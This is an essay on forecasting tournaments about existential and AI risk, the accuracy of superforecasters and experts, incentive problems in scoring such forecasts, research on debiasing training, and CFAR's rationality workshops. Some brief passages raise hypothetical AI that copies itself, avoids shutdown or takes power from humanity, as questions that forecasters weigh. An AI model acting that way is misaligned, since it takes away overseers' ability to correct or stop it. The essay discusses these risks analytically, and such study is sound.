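From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team read another team's arguments. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The Extinction Tournament* that the plan was for the experts to supply knowledge and the superforecasters to supply skill at prediction, and that together they would converge on good answers.

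They did not converge. The table shows the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published.

| Probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |

The groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe, six for extinction and eight for extinction from AI, so they disagreed most where there is the least historical evidence to go on.

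According to Karger and colleagues, four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. This would be puzzling if participants had weighed each other's arguments as Bayes' rule requires. Karger and colleagues suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely because they did not risk being embarrassed by the results. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But someone who sincerely thinks the danger will come from much more powerful AI would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Lack of effort may also have mattered, since some participants later complained online that many people in their groups hardly joined the discussion.

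### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how participants did.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

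Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats five in six of the others. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

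Taking the median of several forecasts cancels out individual errors but not shared ones, and it helps less when many of the forecasters are poor. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs did as well as the professionals, while a team of all 274 did far worse.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the rest.

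This result is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that skill is irrelevant to judging extinction. If the participants were about equally skilled, most of the difference between their scores on 38 questions was luck, which would not correlate with their views on anything. Skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may also have little to do with skill at judging AI. But the result does mean that nobody can defend either 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent by saying that the better forecasters in the tournament favoured it.

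### Four surprises about AI

The groups did differ on the questions about AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

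| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The last column gives likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four results were independent pieces of evidence, we could multiply the ratios:

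2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress would now be more than 98 per cent sure that the experts were.

The four results are not independent, though, because they all depend on how fast AI improves. A single belief about speed could explain every row. In the extreme case, all four outcomes happen if progress is fast and none happens if it is slow, so they count as only one result. Superforecasters gave that result a probability of about 10 per cent and experts about 25 per cent. The ratio is 2.5, so the person who started undecided should be only 72 per cent sure.

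The superforecasters seem to have held such a belief. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* put their forecasts into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power to train AI that transforms society. The model gave a median date of about 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in her 2020 estimate and 2040 in her 2022 estimate.

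The experts may have been right to expect fast progress in AI only because people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. They also expected fast progress in climate technology, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

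Most importantly, the four results are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and they bear on the risk of extinction only to the extent that someone's estimate of that risk depends on the date. A forecaster could predict the olympiad medal and still be wrong about whether much more capable systems would try to take power from humanity, or would succeed.

### AI progress since the tournament

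Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. The 339 experts in a regular survey that began in 2025 gave AI a 60 per cent chance of helping to solve one by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution that year at only 5 per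 cent (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). That September OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI agents had found.

Todd also underestimated AI progress, although he was more optimistic than most. He expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions, but it reached 94 per cent by September. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on national income or employment. The errors were therefore mainly about what AI can do, and less about how quickly it changes the wider world.

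A long run of surprises in one direction makes some people look more skilled than they are. Anyone who had predicted fast progress every year since 2022, whatever the evidence, would have an excellent record by now. How people respond to being wrong is a better sign of skill, and superforecasters do well by that measure. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The scale runs to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Superforecasters' average answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase among experts, whose average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

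On some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups also forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already reported a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

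The superforecasters who estimated a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction therefore expected much slower progress than superforecasters expect today, and it would be a mistake to quote that estimate as superforecasters' current view.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score

People usually reward honest forecasting with a rule such as the Brier score, which is lowest on average for someone who reports exactly what she believes. This works only if she cares about her score equally whether or not the event happens. Suppose she believes the probability is p, reports q, and cares w times as much about her score if the event happens. She then tries to minimise

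w × p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²,

and her best report is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If w is 1, her best report is p. But nobody can collect a prize after extinction, so w is 0 and her best report is 0, however worried she is.

Forecasters have the opposite incentive for events that could happen at any time, such as a volcanic eruption or a technological breakthrough. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that organisers can score these forecasts as soon as the event happens, but otherwise have to wait until the deadline. People prefer early rewards, so w is above 1. If w is 1.5, someone who believes the probability is 10 per cent does best by reporting 14 per cent. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this effect in data from the forecasting site Metaculus, and conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that they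 happen early.

The same person could thus have a reason to exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive and understate the chance that it kills everyone. How much this matters depends on how much forecasters care about points and prizes. The incentive to exaggerate evidently did not stop them from underestimating AI.

Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say, so organisers can reward forecasts within weeks instead of waiting for the event. They might ask two teams that can't communicate to predict each other's median probability of extinction by 2100, and pay whichever comes closer. If each team expects the other to study the evidence carefully, its best strategy is to do the same. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the 2022 call for participants, presented the tournament as a chance to test this and other methods.

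The method rewards agreement rather than accuracy. If both teams share a mistaken assumption about AI, they will predict each other well and earn the full reward. Participants also have no reason to use information that only they have, because it won't affect the others' answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported in 2023 that the tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of risk. This could mean that people with better judgement are less worried, but it could also happen if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1 per cent, and everyone guesses halfway between that and their own estimate. A participant whose estimate is 1 per cent will predict the median perfectly, while one whose estimate is 9 per cent will guess 5 per cent and score badly, even if 9 per cent is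 right. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

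During the study, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Misunderstanding seems a poor explanation for the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

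The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas by 2100. The median answer was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. If the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe rose in proportion, raising their 90 per cent to 100 would increase that estimate from 0.12 to only 0.13 per cent.

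The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. This difference helps explain why their estimates were so much closer when the question covered a thousand years and more kinds of harm. It also means that the record on AI progress has some bearing on the dispute after all, because a sceptic who came to expect the transition this century instead of in the 25th should move part of her long-run risk estimate to before 2100.

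Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which also underlies the no-change rule that did so well on most of the 38 questions. The concerned participants started instead from the comparison with other species, pointing out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

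A commenter on the institute's summary thought the outcome should worry the concerned group. He argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, it is probably not strong enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. This has some force, but superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on other subjects, and on AI they had been the most wrong of the groups.

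Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said that such a demonstration would change their minds, which theoretical arguments had not done, and the concerned group would be less worried if years passed without one. Yet on average they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups by only 1.2 points. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that some of their confidence came from the people around them.

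### What the expert panel expects in 2026

The institute's panel has since estimated how much the speed of AI progress affects the danger. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The table adds their estimates without either assumption, and those of four leading AI models, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

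| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Assuming rapid progress multiplies the experts' estimate for 2100 by five. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different, but it suggests that settling how fast AI is improving would not resolve most of such a disagreement. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Alexander gives the example of an election. A bad economy can help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, so a forecast of a bad economy if the opposition wins doesn't show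 that its victory would cause one. Similarly, rapid AI progress may coincide with weak regulation.

The same experts expect rapid AI progress to bring large benefits. In the next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. They expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

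Results from AI models also suggest that forecasting skill does not settle whose estimates to trust. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test of short-range forecasting. But nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe by 2050, and the four models behind the last row of the table, all among the most capable available, gave chances ranging from 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

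The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, but if he hasn't, it will be 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.1, in the superforecasters' favour, which is hardly any evidence.

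## Can training make judgement less biased?

Forecasting records don't show whose estimates of extinction to trust, but people might still be able to improve their own judgement. Debiasing is any training, tool or change of procedure meant to reduce a cognitive bias. Some debiasing works, at least on problems with known answers, but the simplest kind, warning people about a bias, does very little.

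### Why a warning seldom works

To act on a warning about a bias, people have to notice that the bias is affecting them, know which way and how far it pushes their judgement, and have a better method to use instead. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that simply teaching people about biases is the cheapest but least effective form of debiasing.

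People find it harder to notice bias in themselves than in others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked them to rate how strongly each applied to themselves and to the average American. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students gave themselves an average of 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap.

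Students in the second class did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination or predicting how long their work would take. People discover these failings when they miss a deadline, but they never get such clear evidence of most biases.

In another experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that an objective measure would rate them lower. Some of the other 60 may have been right, but if about half of the 91 really were above average, at least 15 of the 60 were wrong.

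Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for the bias blind spot besides vanity. People look for bias in their own thoughts, although bias mostly works unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, and so conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased.

Part of the effect may come from how researchers ask the question. Mandel, Collins and colleagues point out in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) that participants first read that people in general show some bias and then rate the average person. A cooperative participant will give the average person a high rating, but the description implies much less about the participant. In their first experiment, with 653 people, 74 per cent put others above the middle of the scale and 50 per cent put themselves there. This fits their explanation but would also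 fit a real blind spot.

Intelligence does not protect people much from bias. Mandel and colleagues describe a study by West, Meserve and Stanovich in which people who scored higher on tests of thinking ability had larger blind spots, and people with large blind spots were generally no less biased when tested. A later study of different biases did not find the link between ability and blind spots. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own side, has very little relation to intelligence.

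### A game, a video and a racing team

More thorough training adds practice and feedback. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a 30-minute video and a computer game that takes about an hour. An American intelligence agency funded the research. In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out certain biases. After each level, they see how biased their choices were and practise on new problems. In one problem, a cook replaces sugar with honey, makes two other substitutions, and the cake turns out well. Players learn that they can test whether the honey was responsible by baking the cake again with sugar and keeping the other two substitutes.

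The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think as we do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the game or the video, and tested them before training, immediately after it and two or three months later. The table shows how far their bias scores fell.

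| | Game, straight after | Game, at follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (243 people, follow-up after 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (238 people, follow-up after 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

These are large changes for an hour of training. In the first experiment, the benefit extended to forms of confirmation bias that the game had not covered. But neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from having taken a similar test before. About a fifth of participants also missed the follow-up, and several of the researchers had helped to make the games.

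The comparison between game and video doesn't have the first problem, because both groups took the same tests. In the first experiment, scores on a test of recognising biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 for people who watched the video, and from 36 to 59 for people who played the game. Yet bias fell more in the players' own answers than in the viewers'. Recognising a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it. For anchoring, though, the game did no better than the video.

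People who take a bias test in a laboratory know they are being tested. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) looked for an effect of training where students had no such reminder. Business students in Paris played the game about the missing neighbour and, in a separate class, solved a case about a car-racing team, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They had to decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at a considerable cost. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, with no obvious pattern. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without a failure, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

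Racing was the wrong choice, and 72.2 per cent of the 108 students who had not yet played the game made it, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19 per cent of the untrained rate. The 2019 article gives 29 per cent, but the society that publishes the journal now gives 19 per cent in its online abstract.

The students picked their own training dates, so more careful students might have signed up earlier. Those who had trained scored slightly higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind, although the training itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked at the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case. The gap was larger in this group: 48 per cent of those who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 73 per cent of those who trained after it. This makes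 self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been better.

Better judgement is also hard to distinguish from caution when the cautious choice is correct. The trained students were less confident and gave fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more arguments against it. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result, but a second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have been a stronger test. This matters for catastrophic risks, because training that only made people more cautious would change their decisions without making their probability estimates more accurate. The researchers say in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that the finding rests on a single field experiment and needs replication.

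### An hour of probability training

The best evidence on training people to judge probabilities comes from the forecasting tournaments in which the first superforecasters emerged. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and scored them on 199 questions about world events over two years. Chang and colleagues followed the experiment for two more years. The training took less than an hour at the start of each year.

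The lessons in the first year had five parts:

- find a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past events, and start from how often the outcome occurred
- extend historical trends, with care
- average several estimates, such as polls and expert panels
- use mathematical models where they exist
- watch for predictable biases, such as overconfidence

One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being prime minister of Italy before 2012. A trained forecaster might start with how often Italian prime ministers had lost office within a few months, then adjust for the news.

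Part of the aim was better calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance, and seven of them happen. Her Brier score is

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25.

She would have got the same score by answering 50 per cent every time. If she learns that she is overconfident and says 70 per cent instead, her score becomes

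(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

A lower score is better, so this is a 16 per cent improvement, even though she knows no more about the events than before. To do much better, she has to tell the more likely events from the less likely ones. If she could identify five events that were certain to happen and gave the other five a 40 per cent chance each, and two of those five happened, she would score 0.12.

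Training improved scores by 10 per cent in the first year, and by 12, 6 and 7 per cent in the next three. The gain was modest but appeared every year, with new questions each time. The analysis excluded people who had answered 30 questions or fewer, so it shows how training affected people who kept forecasting. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters in these tournaments were only about 3 per cent overconfident to begin with, and that training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 per cent.

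It is less clear which lessons helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked a box for each principle they had used to explain a forecast. Comparison classes were the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy, and lessons about political institutions and leaders showed no benefit. But people chose when to use each principle, so they may have used comparison classes mainly when they already understood the question well. In some years trained forecasters also updated their forecasts more often, which accounts for part of their advantage.

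Experience alone did little. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had competed before got the same average score as untrained newcomers. Working in a team helped more than training did. The table shows average second-year scores for forecasts made midway through the period a question was open. The tournament used an older form of the Brier score, which on yes-or-no questions is double the score described above.

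| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Superforecasters, who worked in teams of their own, scored 0.19. An hour of training therefore closes only a small part of the gap between an ordinary volunteer and the best forecasters.

### How long it lasts and how far it spreads

The game's effects lasted at least two or three months in online tests. In the racing case, 57 per cent of students who had trained up to 11 days earlier chose to race, compared with 63 per cent of those who had trained at least 43 days earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but with only 57 students in the second group, the study could easily have missed some fading of the effect. Trained forecasters kept their advantage to the end of an eight-to-ten-month tournament year, though they could reread the lessons at any time.

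Skill in one subject often fails to transfer to another. Weather forecasters give well-calibrated chances of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge, according to research that Morewedge and colleagues review. Doctors, like patients, change their preferences between treatments depending on whether they see the same results as survival rates or death rates. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. Longer courses have a better record, and studying statistics or taking a graduate degree in psychology or medicine does seem to make people more likely to apply statistical reasoning to everyday problems. However, Chang and colleagues point out that studies of such courses usually lack random assignment, so the students who chose them may already have differed from those who didn't.

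### Changing the procedure instead of the person

Instead of training people, an organisation can change how they reach a judgement, sometimes just by changing a unit. Replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons over 100 miles, while going from 34 to 50 saves 0.9. Many people think the second change saves more, but the right answer is obvious when the figures are in gallons per 100 miles. People don't have to remember any training to benefit from the new unit, but it helps only with cars.

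Other procedures apply more widely. A forecasting team can require everyone to write down a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, before discussing the details of a case. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that teaching people to forecast from comparison classes reduces base-rate neglect more than pointing out the neglect does. A team can also ask members to list reasons why their first answer may be wrong, or to make a second estimate later and average the two.

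Applying these procedures to existential risk raises problems that mostly don't arise in ordinary forecasting. People disagree about the comparison class, as the two sides did in the eight-week debate about AI risk. Considering the opposite can also shift an estimate just by breaking one side into specific possibilities, as support theory predicts, so a team using the method should have everyone list both ways to survive and ways to perish.

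Paying people for accuracy is another change of procedure, but it can't help someone who doesn't know how to correct the error. Morewedge and colleagues warn that stronger incentives can make a bias worse if people put more effort into the wrong correction.

### Help from language models

A language model can carry out some of these procedures for a forecaster, such as suggesting comparison classes or producing counterarguments. It may also pass on its own biases, depending on the model and the task.

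Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on scenarios designed to bring out eight biases. The models' answers fitted the bias in 18 to 57 per cent of cases, and larger models tended to do better. Some of the standards for bias are doubtful. In one example, which describes an electrician and a therapist, it counts as bias to guess that the one in overalls is the electrician. This is a reasonable guess, because clothes are evidence about someone's job. In another, it counts as bias to prefer a certain 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average, which many careful people would do. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

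Warnings seem to work no better on models than on people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions about events in late 2024, with 38 sets of instructions. Telling the models to beware of anchoring or overconfidence barely changed their Brier scores. Asking them to start with a base rate improved scores by 0.011, which could be chance. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning worsened scores by 0.03, a noticeable loss given average scores between 0.21 and 0.23. The models gave more extreme probabilities under this instruction, apparently without better reasons.

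Those models were well behind the best human forecasters, but by July 2026 a newer one had caught up with superforecasters on short-range questions. In the second year of the tournament, superforecasters' scores (lower is better) were about half those of untrained people working alone, a much larger difference than training made. An ordinary forecaster with a question about the next few months is therefore likely to gain more accuracy by adopting a leading model's probability than from an hour of lessons, though doing so would not improve their own judgement.

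A model is a weaker check on estimates of extinction, because it may only be repeating a published figure.

### Training for questions nobody can mark

All the successful training used problems whose answers could be checked. The game told players how biased they had been at the end of each level, and the racing case had a correct decision. Questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. Researchers from the tournament say in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* that any skill needs an environment stable enough to learn from and opportunities to practise, and that their forecasters saw new accuracy scores as each question closed. Someone who estimates the chance of human extinction gets no such score, even after long training or a residential workshop.

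Some of the training should still carry over. People can spot a contradiction such as the conjunction fallacy without waiting to see what happens, and practice with the rules of probability may help them avoid it. In the second game experiment, errors caused by representativeness, which also causes the conjunction fallacy, fell more than any other kind. But estimates can be consistent with each other and still all be a hundred times too high or too low.

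Calibration practice is unlikely to correct an error of that kind, because tournaments offer little feedback on small probabilities. The second year of the tournament had 114 questions. Suppose that every one concerned an event with a true probability of 1 per cent, and that a forecaster gave each one 0.1 per cent. The chance that none of the events would happen is 0.99¹¹⁴, or about 32 per cent, and in that case she would have no sign that all her estimates were ten times too low. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI have differed by far more than a factor of ten.

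Training can change such estimates, as the short lesson on expected value did in the experiment by Coleman and colleagues. But the researchers could not check whether the lesson had made people more accurate. With a question about an election, they could have waited for the result and compared the estimates with it.

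## What did rationality workshops change, and how did they become tied to AI risk?

Researchers have mostly tested debiasing lessons that take about an hour. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity in the San Francisco Bay Area, instead ran retreats of four or five days where people practised thinking and acting more effectively. It began work in 2012, after trial workshops in 2011. One of its founders, Anna Salamon, had worked on AI risk since 2008. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, written for CFAR in December 2025, she put attendance at programmes of four and a half days or longer at about 1,900, which counts some people more than once.

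Dozens of these guests went on to work on AI risk. They may have learned to reason better and seen the danger, or they may have made friends with people who already worried about it.

### Three of the techniques

A typical workshop had about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. The guests took small classes and practised on problems from their own lives.

One technique was the if-then plan, which CFAR calls a trigger-action plan and psychologists call an implementation intention. Someone who wants to exercise more might decide "when I finish breakfast, I will put on my running shoes." This ties the action to an event she can't miss, so she doesn't have to rely on remembering her decision every day. The same method could help against a bias. A forecaster might decide that whenever she is about to write down a probability, she will ask herself which numbers she has recently seen.

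Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it proved false. Suppose Ann wants to ban cars from a city centre and Ben does not. Ann would give up the idea if a ban would ruin the shops, and Ben would accept a ban if it wouldn't. The effect on shops is a crux for both, so they can look at what happened in other cities instead of repeating their conclusions. The two sides in the eight-week debate about AI risk also looked for cruxes, but they expected that settling even one of the best would close only a small part of the gap between them.

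In goal factoring, a person lists what she gains and loses from an activity and looks for other ways to get each benefit. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, by CFAR (2017), describes how a doctoral student, Benya Fallenstein, used it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute is now called, had discussed hiring her, but leaving her degree felt impossible, and she found it hard to explain why. Talking to a CFAR staff member soon after a workshop in 2013, she worked out what bothered her, saw that she could fix it, and made plans to join MIRI. The technique apparently helped her think, and the conversation also helped MIRI recruit her.

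### One year later

CFAR's main study of its workshops compared participants' survey answers from about a week before they attended with their answers roughly a year afterwards. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys reports that 196 people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015 completed the first survey and 135 of them (69 per cent) completed the second. The study had no control group. The table shows all 24 changes in the study's summary, in standard deviations of the first survey's answers. Positive numbers are improvements.

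| Area | Statistically significant | Not statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work or studies 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; confidence in solving problems 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that one can change 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
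| Behaviour | Emotions help with goals 0.41; finding useful techniques 0.34 | A logic puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; motivation at work 0.24 | Efficiency 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

Chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 24 measures, so it can't explain 13. But most of the measures concern how people feel about themselves and their work. Keys did not focus on whether participants formed more accurate beliefs, the outcome that matters most for judging AI risk.

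The survey included four tests of bias or reasoning. To stop people from practising on the same questions, Keys gave each test to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left too few answers to detect miscalibration, anchoring or framing effects, even in the sample as a whole. Participants may still have had these biases, but the study can't show whether the workshops reduced them.

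The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, who is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The share of correct answers rose from 34 per cent before the workshop to 43 per cent afterwards. With about 120 answers in total, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 27.

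The other improvements may not all be due to the workshops. The two largest were in approaches to projects and the usefulness of emotions, but the workshops had taught the "good" answers to those questions, so Keys advises putting less weight on them. People who gained nothing may also have ignored the second survey. If everyone who ignored it had stayed the same, the rise in life satisfaction would shrink from 0.17 to 0.12 and the rise in conscientiousness from 0.24 to 0.17. Keys found some evidence against a large distortion. Extra reminders raised the response rate for the last two workshops to 88 per cent, and the average improvement for those workshops was the same as for the whole sample.

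Steady growth with age is unlikely to explain why the guests, who were 27 on average, improved. The gap between surveys ranged from about 6 to 18 months, and people with longer gaps had not improved more. However, people who sign up when they feel stuck might recover within six months without any help. Keys asked five colleagues whether guests tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives, and their guesses averaged close to neither.

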